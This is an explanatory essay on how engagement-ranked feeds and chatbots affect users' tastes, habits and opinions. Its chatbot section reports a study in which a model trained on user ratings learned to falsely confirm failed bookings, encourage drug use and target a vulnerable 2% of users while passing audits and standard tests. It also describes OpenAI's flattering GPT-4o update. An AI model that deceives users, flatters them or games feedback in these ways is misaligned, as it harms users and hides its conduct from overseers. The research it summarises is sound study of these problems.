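A much larger experiment let people try what they had said they wanted. For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict which articles a person would "actually" want to read and another to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, using the actual model for one group, the ideal model for another and a random choice for the third. The ideal model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual model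 was more likely to suggest a celebrity paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed.

| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
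| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

This result gives both sides some support. People enjoyed the scandal article more, so their clicks were not simply mistakes. Yet they thought the finance article was a better use of their time, and they said they would pay more per month for the service that recommended it. They were also slightly more willing to return to that service. But they never had to pay, and they read only one article, so their greater willingness to return might disappear after a month of personal finance tips.

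### Paying for a lock

When surveys ask about good and bad uses of time, people may give the answers that sound respectable. Economists can partly avoid this problem by observing what people do when they have a way to restrain themselves. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

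The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the other participants, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Habits aren't necessarily harmful, since people also form them around things they are glad to do.

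Other participants could set daily limits, after which the app blocked Facebook or whatever else they had chosen. Nobody paid them to do so, but 89% used the limits, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they always stopped when they meant to.

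Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, an average of 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), also reports that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. The price they put on a lock may therefore understate how much they need one.

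This is the best evidence that people spend more time on these apps than they intend. It does not show how much of the excess comes from engagement ranking. People might also overuse a chronological feed, and web browsers have no feed of their own. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same limits to people whose feeds are ranked differently and compare how much each group uses the limits.

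Conditions have also changed since 2020, mainly because short videos have spread to every large platform. Bao (2026), in *''Just One More Clip''*, argues that short clips make self-control harder because each is a small commitment. Somebody who thinks of starting a film at 11 p.m. knows it will take two hours and may decide against it, but a 30-second clip never seems worth refusing, even if they have already watched 200.

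Limits may also work less well outside the experiment, in which researchers helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people chose a limit by asking how much time on an app they could tolerate. These people may have ended up using the app for longer, perhaps because they treated the limit as an allowance. But in one of these experiments, people who had to choose a limit of only 10 to 40 seconds spent less time than people with no limit.

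### Why people keep coming back

A sceptic can accept most of these findings and still think feeds serve people well. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most said their phones made their lives better, while 19% said worse. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching users from a chronological feed to an engagement feed made them use X more.

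Monetary estimates also suggest that users gain more from platforms than they lose through overuse. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of the yearly benefit to American users from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Someone can waste an hour a week on YouTube and still be much better off for having it. But such estimates leave out the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

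Participants whom Allcott and colleagues paid to use social media less reported only slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. They could concentrate better, but the researchers found no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The reduction lasted six weeks at most, which may be too short for larger changes to appear.

In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps returning must expect to gain something, as the sceptic argues. But the woman in the invented example returns when the feed is 75% moreish, although she gains only 1 from it and a less moreish feed would give her 4. Her return shows that the feed is better than nothing, which is a low standard for a company that could choose among thousands of rankings.

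Opening the app may not show that people want to use it if opening it is itself an impulse. Over 70% of participants in the 2020 experiment often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and few people weigh the pros and cons at that moment. A notification or a link from a friend can also bring someone into the feed before they have decided to visit it.

The sceptic's doubts about stated preferences are harder to answer. People may say they want balanced reporting to make a good impression. They may also sincerely want it but be wrong about how much they would enjoy it, as the article experiment suggests. This objection doesn't apply to the demand for limits, because people gave up time on apps they enjoyed without being asked. But while that shows they wanted less of the feed, it offers little evidence of which posts they wanted in it.

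### Telling value from impulse

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several measurements that a company could make to find out whether its feed is closer to crisps or to salad.

| Measurement | If people stay because they value the feed | If people stay on impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after short and long sessions | Rises with length | Falls once sessions pass a certain length |
| Time people meant to spend and time they spent | Close together | Far apart |
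| A pause between items | Most people carry on | Many people leave |
| A change that lengthens visits | As many people visit, or more | Fewer people visit |

In the invented example, the woman wants to watch two videos but watches five, so a survey should find that she regrets about three-fifths of her viewing. Companies could also compare how autoplay affects different subjects. If it makes people spend much longer on celebrity gossip but hardly affects science videos, gossip is probably more moreish, and companies should rely less on watch time as a sign that people value gossip.

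Each measurement can mislead by itself. Loneliness may cause a man both to scroll for three hours and to report an unhappy evening. To rule this out, a company would have to randomly assign similar people different feeds and see how the link between time and satisfaction changed. A pause would have to appear outside the ranked feed, unlike the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform.

A direct test would have people use an engagement feed for a month and another ranking for a month, then choose one for the next month without being able to switch. Choosing in advance would let them decide on reflection rather than impulse, and having used both feeds would make them less likely to give an idealised answer. If most people chose the engagement feed, the claim that it exploits their impulses would be much weaker. If most chose the other feed, but a similar group who could switch at any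 time drifted back to the engagement feed, that would support the critics' claim in a way that long sessions cannot.

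## Whether feeds change opinions and tastes

In simulations, software learned to shift users' preferences. Experiments on real people can show how much working feeds do so.

These experiments measure changes in opinions, habits and tastes. An opinion is what somebody believes or favours on an issue, such as the minimum wage. A habit is something they do routinely, such as opening an app at breakfast. A taste is what they like and want more of, such as gossip or history videos. A feed might change one of these without changing the others.

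### A star rating and a sitcom

Early evidence comes from a laboratory study done when shopping and film sites often showed customers a predicted star rating for each item. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people an episode of a little-known sitcom and gave them a made-up prediction of how they would rate it, presented as coming from a recommender system. People who saw a prediction of 1.5 stars out of 5 gave the episode 2.8 on average, those who saw 4.5 gave it 3.5, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.2.

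In a second experiment, the researchers used a working recommender system and raised its real predictions by 1.5 stars for one group and lowered them by 1.5 stars for another. The two groups' ratings ended up about half a star apart. The effect depended on trust in the system, because when the researchers described it as an early test version, the gap shrank to a quarter of a star, too small to distinguish from chance.

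The effect was the same whether people saw the prediction before or after watching the episode. A prediction shown afterwards cannot have changed how much they enjoyed it, so the predictions probably affected people's ratings more than their enjoyment. This is weak evidence that tastes changed, but it shows how a system can look more accurate than it is, because people's ratings move towards its predictions and engineers then use those ratings to judge the system.

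### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics ran the best-known tests of working feeds on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uvncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. The chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarisation over political issues, affective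 polarisation or political knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* records that the team had expected it to reduce polarisation over political issues.

One related experiment showed users fewer reshared posts, and another showed them fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Neither changed their attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

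However, Facebook's algorithmic feed, which Guess and colleagues used for comparison, was changing during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) note that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed's ranking in those months to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed. This figure is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the changes covered only part of the period.

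The finding on attitudes may therefore reflect an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm. If the usual version made people angrier, they might have calmed down more after leaving it.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Algorithmic feeds were the default on Facebook and Instagram, so the 2020 experiments could measure the effect of removing the algorithm but not of introducing it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both changes on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement.

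At the start, 76% of their American participants used X's algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had switched feeds, in either direction, and the rest had kept the one they started with. The table gives the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

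| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | -0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

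Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone in the middle past about 5% of the population. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25% called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed.

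Neither switch made people more likely to call themselves Republicans or changed how they felt about the two parties. Opinions about current events may be easier to change than party loyalties held for decades. The shift in views came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, so even the combined effect of 0.12 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21.

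The researchers also recorded what each feed contained. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. Liberal posts made up about a third of both, so people who switched moved right while still seeing roughly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Switching made a much larger difference to who wrote the posts. News organisations' share fell from 27% to 11%, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. People may have changed their minds because they saw more conservative activists, less news reporting, or both, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

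### Why switching it off might do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes whom people follow. Among participants who shared their account names, 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The accounts people followed would continue to shape what they saw even after they switched the algorithm off.

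Suppose a woman follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithm shows her posts by three activists who each post 20 times a day, and she follows them. If she then returns to the chronological feed, 60 of its 160 daily posts will come from the activists, although they are three of the 103 accounts she follows.

These numbers are invented, but the recorded feeds are consistent with the explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. This comparison includes only the minority of participants who installed a browser extension.

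If this explanation is right, the X and Facebook results are consistent. Most Facebook users in 2020 had already spent years choosing friends and pages with the algorithm's help, and three months of chronological posts would not undo those choices. The explanation would also account for why leaving a platform can have political effects, since people who leave no longer see the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 found less support for Trump among people who deactivated, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Because deactivation also removes everything else on the platform, these experiments support the explanation only indirectly.

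Nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been a more direct test. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. They were older and more educated than the others and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but the researchers did not measure traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

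Facebook and X also differ in their users, their owners and the amount of politics they carry. These differences or Meta's emergency changes could explain why the two studies disagree, but neither explains why switching off the algorithm had no clear effect on X. The studies do partly agree, since both measured affective polarisation and neither found a change.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

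Switching between feeds replaces many posts at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, followed 1,256 American users of X for ten days during the 2024 election campaign.

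A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as polarising. After three days with no changes, a browser extension moved polarising posts far down the feeds of one group and added more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

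People who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. The extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day in the first group but added only 11 in the second, so adding a few polarising posts may have about as much effect as moving many down.

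The changes also affected people's emotions as they scrolled. Those who saw fewer polarising posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported similar increases. The survey after the experiment found no detectable difference in either emotion. A bad mood may pass sooner than a worse view of one's opponents, but nobody measured how long the worse view lasted.

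Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation when people switched to X's own algorithm. This is compatible with the findings of Piccardi and colleagues, who cut exposure to polarising posts by 91% in one group, a much sharper contrast than a platform's own settings are likely to produce. They showed that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that the ranking X chose had done so. The later experiment by Stray and colleagues, which reordered feeds for up to six months, also found a small effect.

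### YouTube and the rabbit hole

A stronger accusation is that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards ever more extreme videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by building an imitation of YouTube and running four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations that the researchers had drawn from YouTube. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

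The slanted system changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with the balanced system, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But their opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which the slanted system moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

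The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect the persuasion. Liu and colleagues also found that the videos YouTube actually recommended after an extreme video tended to be slightly more moderate.

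These results count against the claim that a slanted set of recommendations quickly radicalises viewers in general. They provide much less evidence about slow or rare effects. The recommendations did not depend on each participant's viewing history, and nobody watched for months. The average could also hide a small, susceptible group. If 1% of viewers moved by half the length of the scale and the rest did not change, the average would shift by only 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect.

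A longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that nudges could lead people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Which changes researchers have measured

Most of these experiments were designed to measure changes in opinion, which turned out to be small or undetectable. Changes in habits were clearer. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm, and X users followed new accounts when they had it. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who were paid to cut their use also kept up part of the reduction after the payments ended.

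Researchers have studied tastes much less than opinions. Someone who follows an activist may have acquired a new interest or found a good source for an old one. It is also unclear whether participants' choices on the imitation YouTube reflect a change in taste, because the slanted system changed which videos were on offer. Even participants who picked videos at random would have watched about 12 percentage points more from the favoured side.

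Policy priorities are a partial exception. Someone who comes to rank immigration above health care wants something different from the government, so the X experiment did find a small shift in preferences. None of the experiments shows that a feed makes people want more gossip or less history.

They also do not test Stuart Russell's claim that feeds make people more predictable. His argument implies that strong preferences of any kind are profitable, so one might expect the algorithm to push Democrats to the left as well as Republicans to the right. On X, Democrats barely moved. This is weak evidence against his account, because the sample was small and predictability was not measured directly.

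To test whether feeds change tastes, researchers could recruit people who had never used an engagement feed and randomly assign them to one of two feeds for a year. Everyone would then spend a month choosing from the same unranked catalogue. At first, the groups might choose differently only because one feed had introduced people to gardening videos and the other had not. If they still chose differently after having time to explore, that would be better evidence that the feeds had changed what they wanted.

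### Small effects on millions of people

A small effect on each person can still matter across a large platform. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across YouTube's audience and over time. About 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly.

A rough calculation for X supports this argument, but the result is very uncertain. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra says that 54 to 55 million American adults use X. If 76% of 54 million use the algorithmic feed, that is about 41 million people. Switching the algorithm on raised the share who called the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, which would be about 2.3 million people. But the estimate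 ranges from 0.8 to 10.2 points, or about 300,000 to 4.2 million people. The calculation also assumes that the algorithm affects everyone as much as it affected regular users who had originally avoided it.

Even 300,000 changed opinions could matter in politics, so a small effect can be important for society when it reaches millions of users. Reaching more users doesn't make the effect on each person any larger, though. The same figures are less alarming as evidence about agency, because most of the people who switched feeds gave the same answer they would have given anyway.

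### From seven weeks to several years

The experiments lasted from under an hour to about six months, while many people have used feeds for over a decade. If every seven weeks on X's algorithm moved opinions by another 0.12 standard deviations, the total would be 0.9 after a year and about 4.5 after five years. The typical user would by that point be to the right of practically everyone in the original population, which is absurd. If each seven-week period added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.24.

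The X experiment offers a clue about which is closer to the truth, because it included people who had used the algorithm before the study.

| Opinion at the end of the study | Kept the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm | Had the algorithm before and kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% |

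After seven weeks, the people who had switched held much the same opinions as the established users, which suggests that the effect appears quickly and then levels off. But this comparison was not randomised, because people had chosen their original feeds, and differences in age, education or politics could hide a slower drift in opinion.

Comparing users with one another also misses any effect on the platform as a whole. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to study such effects. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then gave every simulated user a chronological feed. Users spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different groups of sources overlapped more, in every simulated month. Engagement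 fell slightly.

An experiment on individual users could have missed this change entirely, which is a good reason not to treat the Facebook result as conclusive. But the simulation measured whom people retweeted, not what they believed, and it took the sources' posts as given, so it could not show politicians changing what they wrote. It also assumed that people never retweet a source they had not retweeted the month before, which rules out the discovery of new accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm has its lasting effect through such discovery.

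### Influence without intent

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift on X looks like a by-product of ranking for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. If conservative activists drew more reactions than news organisations in 2023, a system that ranked posts by likely reactions would promote the activists' posts even if its designers had no political aim.

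The experiment cannot rule out that the company tuned the ranking to suit its owner, Elon Musk. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

None of these experiments shows a system steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, as the software did in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. Researchers would have to retrain the platform's algorithm to apply their test for tampering, but outsiders can change only what a user sees.

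A company could run a closer test by training two versions of its feed, one rewarded only for immediate reactions and the other for reactions over several months. The warning sign of tampering would be that a user mostly ignored a series of posts, then engaged more heavily with other posts they would have skipped at the start. A difference between the two versions alone would not show tampering, because rewarding long-term reactions would also discourage clickbait.

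## Whether more capable AI strengthens the algorithm or the user

Experiments on working feeds have found small effects on people's opinions, but a feed can only choose among items that already exist. A chatbot can write new material, answer objections and adapt to what the user has just said. If AI's influence over people is going to grow as the dystopian argument predicts, chatbots are a good place to look for early signs. The same abilities could also help users, because software that can read and write could sort through a platform's content for them.

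### Chatbots trained on approval

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and companies can use these ratings as free training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training could change a chatbot's behaviour. The researchers began with a small version of Meta's Llama model that already had safety training and rarely did anything harmful. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the answers the simulated users had liked and away from those they had disliked.

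Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because users could not see the error and rewarded the good news. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political views.

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like conversations with only 2% of users rewarding this. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the rest sound advice. An auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable group. This chatbot also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

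Safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they were three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips.

The simulated feeds described earlier benefited from changing a user's tastes only when they planned ahead. In this experiment, most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, but a short horizon offers little protection when the user rewards a harmful answer immediately. Williams and colleagues simulated the users and chose what they would reward, so the experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but it doesn't show how many people would.

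### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model's responses validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

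Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

This is a clear real-world case of a company improving a measured score while making its product worse. It also counts against the prediction that people under a system's influence will not object, because user feedback helped lead OpenAI to reverse the update. Subtler influence might have lasted longer, since a chatbot that flattered only the most receptive 2% of users would probably have drawn far fewer complaints.

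### How persuasive chatbots are

Experiments on political persuasion partly test Yuval Noah Harari's formula, in which the power to influence people grows in proportion to computing power and data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind about a political issue. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale.

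More computing power made models more persuasive, but not in the way the formula suggests. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, so doubling it would add only about half a point. Giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4 points. Further training after the initial stage could matter more than either. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Training a small, freely available model for persuasion raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a far larger GPT-4o from 2024. A group that wants to persuade people therefore may not need the most powerful model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

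In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
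| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims, and these persuaded them about as well as accurate ones did.

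Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long. But people talk to chatbots repeatedly, and the experiment did not test daily conversations over a year.

AI can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes increased people's likelihood of signing a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures.

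The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbots. A real campaign would first have to get people's attention, which Hackenburg and colleagues suggest may be harder than finding the right argument. Companies with popular feeds or assistants already have that attention, so they may gain the most power from more persuasive AI. These experiments measured how persuasive models can be when instructed to persuade. They do not show that ordinary assistants try to persuade people, or that chatbots change tastes as well as opinions.

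### Advertising in the conversation

Advertisers give companies a reason to use this ability. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying them |
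|---|---|---|
| High position in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First position in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The position of the sponsored books made little difference, but when the chatbot argued for them, the share of people who chose one was nearly three times the share with search. The labels did not reduce that share by a statistically clear amount. People whom the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points. As with feeds, people's satisfaction with a choice is weak evidence of how they came to make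 it.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. The labelled advertisements appear below the answer, and the company chooses them using the current conversation, past chats and past responses to advertisements, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. OpenAI says the advertisements do not influence the answers. This design is closer to placement than to argument, so the book experiment is mildly reassuring about it. But the experiment also suggests how much an advertiser would gain if the answer itself favoured its product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it would be "catastrophic" to let advertisers pay for a better ranking.

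The number of advertisers on ChatGPT rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and shows advertisements in 89 countries. OpenAI is also expanding its tools for measuring how well advertisements work, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It could train ChatGPT to improve those measurements if it ever stopped separating advertisements from answers. A former OpenAI researcher who resigned over the advertising plan warned that users' private fears and beliefs could be used to manipulate them, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

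Companion apps, which offer conversations with an artificial friend or partner, could create a similar conflict without any advertisements. If a company trained its companion to prolong conversations, the training would reward replies that made a lonely user reluctant to say goodbye. Generated video would remove a different limit, which is that feeds can now show only what people have posted. If a man lingered on videos of road accidents, a video generator could keep making new versions and learn which held him longest. These are predictions from how such training works, and none of the experiments above tested a companion app or a feed of generated video.

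### An agent that works for the user

A feed needs records of millions of people's behaviour partly because it learns what a video is like from who watches it. A language model can examine the video or post directly and ask the user what they want. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, argue that a personal recommender system could therefore work without mass surveillance, and that a small company or even an individual could run one. Their design has four parts:

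1. a description of the user's preferences in ordinary language, which the user can read and correct
2. a record of what the system has already shown
3. a way to collect new items, from one platform or from across the web
4. a language model that compares the items with the description and the record, then chooses and orders them

A woman might ask for history documentaries, her friends' news and nothing about celebrities. Her agent, software that can carry out a series of steps for her, would check several social networks, blogs and newsletters and return a single list. She could ask why an item was there and correct the description of what she wants if the answer was wrong. When people type requests into a platform's own feed, the company still decides how much weight to give them, but with her own agent, nobody would balance her request against engagement. Like third-party ranking, the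 agent would also loosen the collective trap.

To do this, the agent needs to be able to read whatever the user can read, including posts that require a login. To follow accounts, hide posts or buy things, it also needs permission to act through her accounts. It needs somewhere to run and somewhere safe to keep a detailed description of her preferences.

Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, built a simple working version. The system starts with the ten recommendations on an item's page, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, picks the most promising one. The software opens that item's page in the background and adds its recommendations to the pool. After eight of these steps, the model selects ten items that fit the user's request. When the request was for five older and five newer films, the original recommendations never met it, while the system's selections met it 68% of the time. For an equal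 mix of cheap and expensive household goods, the system raised the success rate from 16% to 64%. Reordering the original recommendations did not help, because the missing items were not among them.

Sato tested the agent on public datasets with a stand-in for the platform's algorithm, and measured the variety of the recommendations but did not ask anyone whether they liked them. The agent could also find new items only by following the platform's own links.

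An AI agent may be better at shopping than at replacing a feed such as TikTok. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues at Spotify (2026) argue that people can delegate a choice most safely when they can state their preferences in advance, they can check the result, and a mistake would do little harm. Booking a nonstop flight for under $500 meets all three conditions, and an agent could compare fares or negotiate a price. Choosing what to watch meets only the third, because people often discover what they want by browsing. Spotify has an interest in people continuing to browse, but the argument fits the experiment in which people struggled to describe the social media feed they wanted. For entertainment, an agent might do better to offer a short list than to make the choice.

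### Who controls the agent

In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) calls agents of this kind "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to stop them from browsing on users' behalf. The history of ad blockers suggests how a company might do this without a ban. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate that one blocker, Adblock Plus, had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. In 2019 Google, which sells advertising and owns the Chrome browser, announced a redesign that limited how many filtering rules an extension could use, citing security and speed. Users can still run the blocker uBlock Origin with all its features only because another browser, Firefox, kept the older system.

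Platforms may prefer to supply the agent themselves. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warn that agents controlled by platforms will be "double agents", which take instructions from users but answer to the companies. Better technology would not remove this conflict because, as *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues, making a model more capable does not make it more benevolent.

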